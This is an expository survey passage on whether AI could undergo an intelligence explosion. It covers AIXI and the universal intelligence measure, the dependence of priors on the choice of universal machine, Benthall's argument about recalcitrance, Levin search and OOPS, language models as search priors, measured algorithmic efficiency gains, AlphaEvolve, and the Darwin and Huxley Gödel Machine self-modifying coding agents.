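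Hutter also suggests that, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which one survives or gains power, as a split second decides many races. He admits that the analogy is weak. The scenario fits the theory poorly, because AIXI considers only computable environments and another AIXI is not computable. *From AGI to ASI* reports that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for other agents of the same kind.

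A better reason to take small differences seriously is that Υ gives complex environments very little weight. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, going from losing every game to winning every game changes Υ by at most 2^(-1000), or about 10^(-301). More complicated environments, such as a stock market, presumably weigh far less. An agent that was also much better in simple environments would gain more, but a decisive advantage in one complex environment could barely raise Υ.

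### How much room there is above humans

The argument now depends on how far humans are below the maximum, which Legg and Hutter could not say. They thought that people should do well in very simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as high as a human.

Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum of intelligence but cannot exclude it. One reason he cannot is that behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be rational once someone identified the right goal. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he knows of no good reason why this progression should end with humans. Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity* describes him as unsure whether minds much more intelligent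 than ours, rather than just faster, are possible.

If humans were already near the maximum, he writes, more advanced minds could differ from ours only in speed and in the information available to them. People could record what these minds did, play it back in slow motion and understand it.

Chess shows that human performance can be far below the maximum in a single domain. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, although perfect play is still out of reach. This counts against the idea that human performance tends to be near the limit, but it does not show how much room there is above humans on a measure that covers all environments. *From AGI to ASI* considers it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems, because computers can be sped up, copied exactly and given more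 memory.

### An explosion on fixed computing power

Hutter also makes a claim that does not depend on AIXI. He imagines a society of software minds running on a fixed stock of computers. These minds would produce inventions, fashions and art, but he thinks an intelligence explosion among them "seems implausible", even if their algorithms improved. He gives no calculation. His closest argument concerns a society that uses new computers only to add members. He says each member's intelligence stays limited because its computing power is limited.

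A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so among those that choose each action within a given time, one must have the highest Υ. AIXI(t,l) does not reach this maximum on the same computer, because it needs far more time per action than the programs it selects from. The existence of a best program does not show that present programs are close to it, so the maximum alone does not rule out an explosion. The argument about AIXI has the same gap.

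Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence does not rule out an explosion either. He notes that many AI algorithms make better decisions when they have more computing power. A program that finds a way to do its present work in a tenth of the time can spend the rest on a deeper search, which may improve its decisions on the same hardware. *From AGI to ASI* puts the gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold a year, though researchers achieved this while their supply of computing power was also growing fast.

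How much the minds can gain on fixed hardware is therefore an empirical question, and diminishing returns may well prove Hutter right. His doubt also applies only while the minds get no new hardware. If each mind's computing power grows, he expects competition to make the minds more intelligent until their society approaches a society of AIXIs.

### A different maximum for each universal machine

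The weights in Υ depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the universal machine (the general-purpose computer) that runs them. Switching machines changes each weight by at most a constant factor. Legg and Hutter recognised in 2007 that this could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows.

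Their main tool is what they call a dogmatic prior. A universal prior gives every environment in their class a positive weight, and each such prior has its own AIXI and its own version of Υ. Take any universal prior, any computable policy (a rule that chooses an action after every possible history) and any ε > 0. They prove that there is another universal prior, the dogmatic one, whose AIXI must follow the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward under the original prior stays above ε.

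The new prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The original mixture of environments gets a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from the policy would end its rewards. It values departing at 0.0099 at most and following the policy at more than 0.01, so it keeps following the policy.

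For example, suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit that an agent predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

Leike and Hutter derive three results about Υ, each of which holds for every ε > 0:

- For any universal prior, there is another whose AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score on the first prior's measure.
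- For any AIXI, there is a universal prior on whose measure it scores at most ε, while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a universal prior on whose measure it scores within ε of the maximum. The policy could be to do nothing.

The proof of the second result gives almost all the weight to an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its rewards. The action that AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other action leads to the highest reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, and changing only the first action can move an agent from the bottom of the scale to the top. A large increase in Υ therefore need not reflect a large increase in ability.

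If the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. The universal machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all keys, the actions don't affect the rewards. AIXI still has the highest intelligence score under this prior, but so does an agent that acts at random.

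Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any other that might beat it, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

One objection is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal requires that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program. This would exclude the scrambling machine for long lifetimes, since its translation program may need m bits. But it would admit a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001 if the policy is simple. That machine needs only about 10 extra bits to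 simulate the standard one, and the translation program in the other direction is mainly a description of the standard machine, the policy and ε, which is short for a simple policy. The proposal also does not specify which machine should be the standard.

Υ has a maximum under every universal prior, but these results show that how close humans come to it depends on the choice of universal machine. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, then for any person some version of Υ gives them a score very close to the maximum. The proof of the second result works for any agent, so another version gives the same person a score of almost 0 while the best agent scores almost 1. Whether humans are close enough to the maximum to rule out an explosion therefore has no definite answer until somebody chooses a machine and justifies the choice.

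Leike and Hutter trace the problem to AIXI's lack of exploration, which leaves the biases of its prior uncorrected. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores more, and its value, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable for any choice of machine. This other form of asymptotic optimality has a similar weakness. An agent can satisfy it by entering a trap with very low rewards, because it can then easily do as well as the trap permits.

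### Universal AI as the end of a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper with Hutter and Legg among its fourteen authors, uses Υ as a rough guide to the future of AI. Human-level systems, called AGI, are about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, ranks above AGI and must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the upper limit, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach.

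Although intelligence has a maximum in this picture, the paper treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating AI systems. According to the paper, an intelligence explosion is possible, but recursive improvement might also fizzle out quickly, and its dynamics are too poorly understood to predict.

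The paper lists seven possible bottlenecks on the way to ASI, and the maximum of Υ is not among them. The seven include shortages of data and money, the growing difficulty of research, and the lack of tests that can show whether a superhuman system has improved. The one closest to a limit at human level is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing cannot form fundamentally new concepts. According to the paper, even if this held for each individual system, large groups of them might still surpass humans.

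The paper also questions whether theoretical limits can predict what AI cannot do, and uses chess as an example. No superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because the search is too long, but programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of that search. A useful limit would have to show that a problem has no good approximate solution, and theorists know much less about such limits.

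Some algorithms provably approximate AIXI better as they get more computing power, but approaching it by brute force would be very slow, because the simplest versions need rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence. Practical systems instead narrow the search with assumptions that are built in or learned from data. These assumptions also limit the system. If they exclude the right answer, more computing power cannot find it, and further progress requires different assumptions.

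The paper acknowledges that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, it suggests training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. The data would then help determine which hypotheses the system favours, whereas AIXI's designer determines this by picking a machine.

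## Whether a system can improve its own prior and search order

The designer of a universal solver sets its prior by choosing the machine or language that determines how long each program is. As part of a case against an intelligence explosion, Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that a system has no intelligent way to improve its own prior.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom models a system's intelligence I as growing at the rate O/R, where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. A system that works on itself adds more to O as it becomes more intelligent, so if R is constant, I grows exponentially. Benthall replies that R could rise too, for instance because a system makes the easy discoveries first. If O and R both rise linearly with I, then I eventually grows at a roughly constant rate, and there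 is no intelligence explosion.

Benthall then examines R for one ability, prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in any domain. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H) / P(D),

where P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H|D) is its probability given the data D. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the average of this over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A system can get better at this in four ways, and Benthall sees an obstacle to each.

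| Factor | Limit | Why it resists improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update | Nothing is more accurate than an exact answer |
| Speed of the calculation | The speed of the hardware | Software cannot exceed it |
| Prior | The true prior | The prior is whatever bias the system did not learn from data, so the system cannot change it intelligently |
| Data | None | Collecting data takes interaction with the world, so the system cannot do it purely on its own |

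He concludes that a system cannot undergo an intelligence explosion by changing its algorithms alone. It would also need faster hardware and better data, and how hard these are to get depends on its environment. He admits the argument is not decisive.

### Accuracy and speed

The first two limits stop improvement only in a system that is already close to them. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, a system has to evaluate every hypothesis, because P(D) is an average over all of them. With 2^80 hypotheses, a machine that evaluates a billion a second would need about 38 million years for one update. Practical systems therefore use approximations, which may be very far from the exact update.

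The speed limit is also weak because hardware limits the number of operations per second, not the number an algorithm needs. If a new algorithm reaches the same answer in a thousandth of the operations, the system becomes a thousand times faster on the same chip. The relevant limit is the smallest number of operations that can solve the problem, and for most problems nobody knows that number.

### Two meanings of "prior"

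Benthall's claim about the prior is true under his definition of the word. He counts whatever a system learns from data as data, so any other change to its expectations could improve them only by luck. But a system that has solved one problem takes the resulting probabilities into the next, where they serve as its prior, so only its first prior is unalterable under Benthall's definition.

The definition also leaves out search. An ideal Bayesian reasoner evaluates every hypothesis, so the order doesn't affect its conclusions. A real system can try only a few, and its prior also determines which ones it tries first. It can improve this order without any new data. For example, it might prove that thousands of its candidate programs always give the same output as one another, and then test only the fastest. It would reach an answer sooner, although the ideal reasoner's predictions would not change.

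### How the prior sets the constant

Schmidhuber defines how well a search can do with a given prior. Let P(p) be the prior probability of a candidate p, and t(p) the time needed to create, run and check it. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T, it solves any problem that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p)·T/n.

A search is n-bias-optimal if it finds any program p that solves the problem within n·t(p)/P(p) steps, where t(p) is the time needed to run and test p and P(p) is its prior probability. It is bias-optimal if n is 1. Levin search uses P(p) = 2^(-l(p)), where l(p) is the length of p in bits, which gives the multiplier 2^(l(p)) in its bound. Because it works in rounds, it is 4-bias-optimal. The huge constant in the bound is therefore the reciprocal of the prior probability of the program that solves the problem.

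Suppose that program needs 10^6 steps and has a prior probability of 2^(-60). A bias-optimal search may then take 10^6·2^60 steps, or about 37 years on a machine that does 10^15 steps a second. If the prior probability were 2^(-20), the same search on the same machine would take about a millisecond, because 40 bits of prior change the search time by a factor of about 10^12.

A prior's probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so at most 2^20 programs, about a million, can have a probability of 2^(-20). Making some programs more probable makes others less so. But a system can hedge by giving half its time to the old prior and half to the new one. On any problem, this takes at most twice as long as using the better prior alone. In the example, the hedged system would still be about 5·10^11 times faster than with the old prior alone if the new prior is good.

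### Shorter descriptions through experience

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, express the same relation in terms of compression. A system that can describe a solution in Δ fewer bits finds it 2^Δ times sooner, so a hint that supplies ten relevant bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. One way to shorten descriptions is to name whatever keeps recurring. Mathematicians turn a sequence of steps they often need into a named theorem, which also makes them more likely to think of using it.

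Programs work the same way. Suppose a language has 64 instructions, all equally probable. A program of ten instructions has a probability of 64^(-10), or 2^(-60), as in the 37-year search. If eight of the ten form a routine that solved earlier problems, the system can add the routine to the language as a 65th instruction. The program then has three instructions and a probability of 65^(-3), or about 2^(-18), and the search takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Every program that doesn't use the routine becomes less probable, by a factor of about five if it has 100 instructions.

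Early attempts to learn a prior this way were less careful. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a version of Levin search that made a program more probable each time it solved a problem, by an amount the designers set in advance. The adjustment could overfit, so that learning from the first problem slowed the search for a solution to the second, and the system could not improve its adjustment rule.

### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

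Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) is meant to avoid both faults. It takes problems in a fixed order and permanently stores every successful program. For each new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on entirely new programs. Both kinds can call the stored programs, or copy and edit them. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow it. OOPS therefore uses the same search to look for both solutions and better search orders.

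The method is 8-bias-optimal, apart from hardware overhead. Splitting its time, doubling its time limit in each round, and undoing the effects of failed programs each slow it by a factor of two.

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a program of a few lines can generate it. To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, and then the n − 1 on top. According to Schmidhuber, earlier learning systems had managed at most five disks, and planning programs on the personal computers of the time tended to fail above 15.

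On its own, OOPS did no better. After a week on a personal computer, with a language of 71 instructions, it had solved the puzzle for no more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for n from 1 to 30. These took about 0.3 days. While working on the sixth task, OOPS found a short recursive program that also solved the remaining 24.

The solver then moved on to the Towers of Hanoi, starting with one disk. After about three days in total, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and it had completed all 30 cases by the end of the fourth day. The program's first three instructions make the instructions of the earlier ones-and-twos program more probable. The other seven build the recursion, and four of those seven come from the earlier program.

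The ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3·10^(-11). Without the boost from the first three instructions, the other seven would have had a probability of 4.5·10^(-14), about 2,000 times smaller. The easier tasks therefore improved the prior by about 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates the speed-up at about 1,000 times, the difference between a few days and several years, but he calculated the longer time from the probabilities rather than by running the search.

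Schmidhuber also helped the system considerably by supplying an instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of pegs, raising the probabilities of some instructions by hand, and choosing the easier tasks. He attributes the speed-up to external information in the order of the tasks. When OOPS is given only one hard problem, nothing leads it to set itself easier ones first, and a badly chosen sequence can waste more time than it saves. Still, a program that OOPS found by searching changed the order of its later search, and OOPS kept the change because it led to a solution. Benthall's argument allows for such a change only as a form of learning from data.

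### Language models as priors

A language model has learned from far more than 30 practice tasks. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) uses a language model to guide a search for programs in special-purpose languages, which are rare in the model's training data. Before the search starts, the model proposes a few programs for the task. Many of them break the rules of the language or give wrong answers, but they often contain useful parts.

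Narcissus, their system, then builds candidate programs step by step and scores each possible step. A step scores higher if proposals that share the program's structure so far continue in the same way, if it rebuilds a fragment that several proposals contain, or if it brings the program closer to the proposals' typical length. A constant added to every score keeps it above zero. The search never calls the language model again, whereas systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve call one throughout.

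Hinnerichs and colleagues compared this with a simpler prior, which scores each instruction by how often the proposals use it, wherever it occurs. They also ran an unguided search. Each method could test up to a million programs per task within 300 seconds. One set of tasks comes from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the other involves manipulating strings of bits.

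| Guidance | ARC puzzles solved, out of 100 | Bit tasks solved, out of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 302 |
| Instruction frequencies, genetic search | 10 | 57 |
| Instruction frequencies, bottom-up search | 12 | 102 |
| Narcissus | 40 | 350 |

The language model's own proposals solved 15 of the ARC puzzles, or 13 counting only programs in the required language. Narcissus started from the same proposals and solved three times as many.

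On the bit tasks, search with a bad prior did much worse than search with no guidance. The proposals solved only about 1% of the tasks outright and left out many necessary instructions. The frequency prior gave those instructions almost no probability, so the search rarely reached them. The search time t(p)/P(p) goes to infinity as P(p) goes to zero. The constant in Narcissus's scores limits this damage in the same way as hedging between two priors.

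In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) rely more on the language model. They show it 100 labelled examples of an unknown yes-or-no rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, and ask for up to five Python programs. They then pick the program that makes the fewest errors on another 100 examples. A search through all ten-character strings would have about 10^21 candidates instead of five. With GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code, the method scored 100% on ten of 13 rules.

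By their analysis, the number of proposals needed is roughly 1/p, where p is the probability that the model proposes a good program. Five proposals include a good one 97% of the time if p is a half, but only 0.5% of the time if p is one in a thousand. The model searched more than the five proposals suggest, because it could test ideas by running code before it answered. Without the ability to run code, the same model reached 100% on only one rule.

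The results also depend on the model's prior knowledge. For prime numbers, it produced the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm. It did no better than chance when the rule depended on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples reveal almost nothing about the rule.

### Where the better prior comes from

OOPS got its better prior from a series of practice tasks, and the language models got theirs from human-written text and code. Achille and Soatto prove a limit on such gains. Training on data makes the search 2^I times faster, where I is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. If one random process q independently generates both the training data and the new solution, I is at most K(q), the length of the shortest program that describes q. If K(q) is 20 bits, even unlimited data can make the search at most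 about a million times faster.

Human writing seems to have no such low limit. Achille and Soatto rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity in which the information shared by two successive n-word passages grows in proportion to n^β. For natural language β is about 0.8, so doubling the length of both passages raises the shared information by about 74%. They assume the law holds at every length.

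The limit K(q) also assumes that the system starts with a prior based on the shortest description of every solution, which no program can compute. A real system starts with a worse prior, so it may gain more. It can also gain from data it computes itself, such as the table of perfect draughts moves mentioned earlier.

### Can a program produce something more complex than itself?

According to a related argument, self-improvement is impossible because no program can produce anything more complex than itself. This premise is correct up to a constant. If a program p prints a program q, then p is also a description of q, so K(q) ≤ K(p) + c for some constant c. Mahoney's result about chains of self-improvement extends this bound to the nth version. If a better program has to be more complex than a worse one, a closed system cannot write a better one.

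The conclusion fails if the system observes anything. If p reads data D before it writes q, the limit on q's complexity becomes K(p) + K(D) + c, apart from a small term, and each gigabyte of unpredictable measurements can raise that limit by up to eight billion bits. A better program also isn't always more complex, as the draughts table shows.

The current form of the argument is about information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start from the data-processing inequality, by which no amount of computing on existing data can add information about the outside world. They then consider a model that learns only to imitate its predecessor. If the predecessor produces outputs with the distribution Q, and the successor has the distribution R, the successor's average error is

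H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is fixed, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. The second term is never negative and is zero when R = Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor, and repeating the process gives no improvement.

Zenil and colleagues do not conclude that self-improvement needs a constant supply of human data. A chess program can generate all its own training games, because the rules determine who has won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a wrong proof, and a clock can show whether a new version of a program is faster. In each case, something outside the model's outputs determines which changes count as improvements, and no person has to provide examples.

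Data can contain more information than a system can yet use. Suppose a list of 1,024 digits has a single 1 in a random place and zeros everywhere else. The list contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A system that has read half the list has obtained 5.5 of those bits on average. Reading the rest gives it the remaining 4.5 bits on average, although the list itself has not changed. A better search order has the same kind of effect, since it lets the system find sooner what the data and the rules already imply.

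When a system does need outside data, the proportion can be small. In a simple model from the same paper, each generation mixes a fraction α of real data with the output of the previous generation. If α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its initial value after 99 generations and continues towards zero, even though the share of real data also approaches zero. If α is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value.

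### Powerful predictors have to be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a theorem that gives the complexity argument a more exact basis. It considers programs that predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, however much time and data that takes. For any predictor p, Legg constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's prediction, so p is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra instructions.

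Every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself, so a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. This limit also applies to self-improvement. A seed program and all the versions it turns itself into count as one predictor, so without outside information they cannot learn all sequences up to a complexity much greater than the seed's.

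Legg describes a predictor of about n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n, which proves that the limit is almost exact. The predictor contains the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough output, then predicts with one that agrees with the sequence so far. No general procedure can compute this number, so a self-improving system could not obtain it just by running longer.

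In practice, time is the tighter restriction. A one-megabyte seed has a complexity of up to eight million bits, so the theorem may allow it to learn every sequence of nearly that complexity. But Legg's method would have to run up to 2^8,000,001 programs. The theorem also applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A predictor that always answers 0 can learn sequences far more complex than itself, as long as they end in an endless run of zeros. The sequences a good predictor fails to learn may be ones constructed by an opponent with a copy of it.

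Legg adds that, beyond a certain complexity, a formal system cannot prove that a predictor has this power, even when the predictor does have it. A Gödel machine therefore could not adopt such a predictor on the ground that it has this power.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a more general doubt about learning a search order. They show that when all possible problems are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average. If a system can learn nothing about its next problem from past ones, any change to its prior helps on some problems exactly as much as it hurts on others.

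Schmidhuber replies that the theorems apply only to problems drawn from a uniform distribution over a finite set. Infinitely many problems cannot all be equally likely, and the problems people care about are usually related. Teachers set exercises that build on one another, and an engineer's next task is often to improve on the last design.

Such problems are unusual. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no rules for inputs of 20 bits, and fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of them can be computed by a program of 6,000 characters or less. A rule chosen uniformly at random would almost certainly have no short description, so nobody could do better than store its answers. Any rule that someone can write down in a few pages is one of the rare exceptions, for which a prior that favours short programs already helps.

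Short descriptions alone are not enough for learning. Achille and Soatto show that if the solutions were a random sample from the prior based on shortest descriptions, past solutions would almost never help find a new one. The problems also have to share something specific, as the two recursive tasks did in Schmidhuber's experiment. Where they do not, OOPS gains nothing from experience, but it loses little, because it still spends a fixed share of its time on new programs.

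### What remains of Benthall's argument

Benthall is right that a system cannot learn new facts about the world by computation alone. But of his four factors, only data has no upper limit, and he lists its resistance to improvement as "unknown". His case against an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how quickly a system can obtain data and hardware, which his model of prediction does not settle.

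He also counts data collection as something a system cannot do autonomously. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system may need no human help and still be in constant contact with the world, for instance by reading instruments and running experiments. Hutter's definition of an intelligence explosion does not require the system to work in isolation.

The time it takes to get data varies enormously between tasks. A computer can play a game to the end or check a short proof in well under a second, so a system can correct its prior for these tasks many times a day. Testing whether a drug prolongs life takes years, however good the system's search order is. Benthall's account of rising resistance fits slow tasks like drug testing much better than fast ones.

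He adds that more data do not always help. If a system learns from a biased sample, even a perfect Bayesian update can make its predictions worse. A system that generates its own practice problems faces this risk because its current prior influences which problems it generates.

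## Gains measured in algorithms and self-modifying systems

How quickly algorithms improve in practice has to be measured. The longest record is of how much computation it takes to train a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, to a given level of performance.

### Computing power for a fixed result

Researchers choose a result, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test), and track from year to year how many operations the most efficient known method needs to reach it. Better chips and larger budgets don't change this count. A common reference point is AlexNet, the neural network that set the standard in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *From AGI to ASI* collects studies in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell about threefold a year. Studies of language models up to 2024 found similar or perhaps higher rates, but over a shorter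 period and with more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that modern AI models gain about sixfold a year.

After six years, a training run that used to take a year takes half a day on the same chips at the threefold rate, or eleven minutes at the sixfold rate. Most of the gain comes from many small changes whose effects multiply, rather than from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design that most language models use.

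Asymptotic optimality does not account for gains of this kind. The studies measure only how much less work the same result takes on a benchmark of fixed size. Nothing in that measurement corresponds to the n in O-notation, so the results don't show whether the order of growth improved or only the constant.

Falling prices are a poorer measure of algorithmic progress because they also reflect better chips and competition between companies. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score with a commercial model fell five- to tenfold a year in one study and thirteenfold in another. For models that anyone can download, the computation needed to run them at a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year.

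Growing computing power may still explain part of the gain, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Over the same decade, chips improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on them grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. If good ideas had stayed equally easy to find, one might expect the extra computing power to have sped up the search, yet efficiency kept improving at roughly the same rate. This suggests that ideas became harder to find and that growing resources made up for it. If so, gains would slow in a society with a fixed stock of computers, as Hutter suspected. We can't tell from the record whether this is right, because computing power and research effort grew together.

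Larger runs can also make a method worthwhile, just as Strassen's algorithm is faster than the schoolbook method only on large matrices.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, searches for better programs by trial and error, as Levin search does, but language models propose the candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to computing on encrypted data, describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, a routine that scores proposed programs. The language models modify programs from a database. The system then compiles and scores the results, and adds only correct, top-scoring programs to the database. It also maintains some variety, for instance in program length, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

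The evaluator works like the checking routine in Levin search, but it gives a score, so the system can build on partial improvements. Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards led the search to valid solutions. Some of the search bias therefore came from the experts.

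Google has used the system on its own data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication routines, circuit design and compiler-generated code, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power, and that one matrix routine became 23% faster, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%.

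Those two figures imply that the routine takes up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would shorten training by only about 5%. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's candidates, which makes this a loop of self-improvement, though the gain is small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%.

AlphaEvolve also improved an order of growth, in a narrow sense. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. Applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen's method is, it lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, which saves about 10% of the multiplications for matrices with 1,024 rows. Theorists already knew methods with much lower exponents, but none of the record-setting ones speeds up a computation that anyone performs. The 23% gain shortened real training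 runs, but it does not appear in O-notation, which omits constant factors.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to proofs about what algorithms cannot do. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new results of this kind for a version of the travelling salesman problem. They concern the difficulty of finding even approximately shortest tours, so they are closer to a useful limit on AI than a proof that exact answers are hard would be. But they apply to the worst case, and practical instances may be much easier.

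### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people choose for it, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine the program being improved also makes the improvements. The system, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), starts with a coding agent, a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run files. The agent edits that software, including its tools and written instructions, to produce a child agent. The language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed.

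The machine then tests each child on coding problems. SWE-bench uses real problems from software projects, and Polyglot uses programming exercises in several languages, such as C++, Rust and Java. The machine keeps a growing tree of agents and can return to earlier ones, so a change that looks unpromising at first may still lead to improvements later. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, better handling of long texts and a way to review proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues also report that the machine clearly outperformed a version without self-improvement, which suggests that better agents were better at making further changes.

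But a good coding agent is not necessarily good at improving agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, compared the measure that guides each search with the best score an agent's descendants later reached. For the Darwin machine's measure, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks but its descendants solve only five of 40, while agent B solves four of ten and its descendants solve 28 of 40. A has the higher score, but its clade has solved 22% of its tasks and B's has solved 64%, so the machine is more likely to modify B. To choose which agent to modify, it draws a random success rate for each one from the range that its clade's results make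 plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

The machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a poor one early. It adds a new agent when the tree has no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, tested about 15 times each on average. A score from 15 tasks can easily be wrong by 13 percentage points, which is another reason to pool the results of a clade.

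Wang and colleagues compared three methods that started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. The third was an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). The table gives scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and on about as many Polyglot tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
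| SICA | 50.0% | Failed partway | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin machine on each benchmark, a difference that could be chance. Its advantage in computing time is much larger. The Darwin machine used 2.4 times as much on one benchmark and 6.9 times as much on the other. Part of the Huxley machine's saving comes from running many tests and modifications at once.

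In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues say in the 2025 version of the paper that they had adjusted the starting agent themselves to reach 53.2%.

To check that the gain was not specific to the benchmark, Wang and colleagues tried the final agent on 207 unseen tasks from a related set. It solved 40.1% of them, against 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for the best human-designed agent using the same language model. Its lead over the human-designed agent was a single task. When they replaced the language model, GPT-5 mini, with the larger GPT-5, the same agent solved 48.8%. Changing the model, which the agent cannot rewrite, therefore added 8.7 points, while the entire chain of rewrites had added 5.3.

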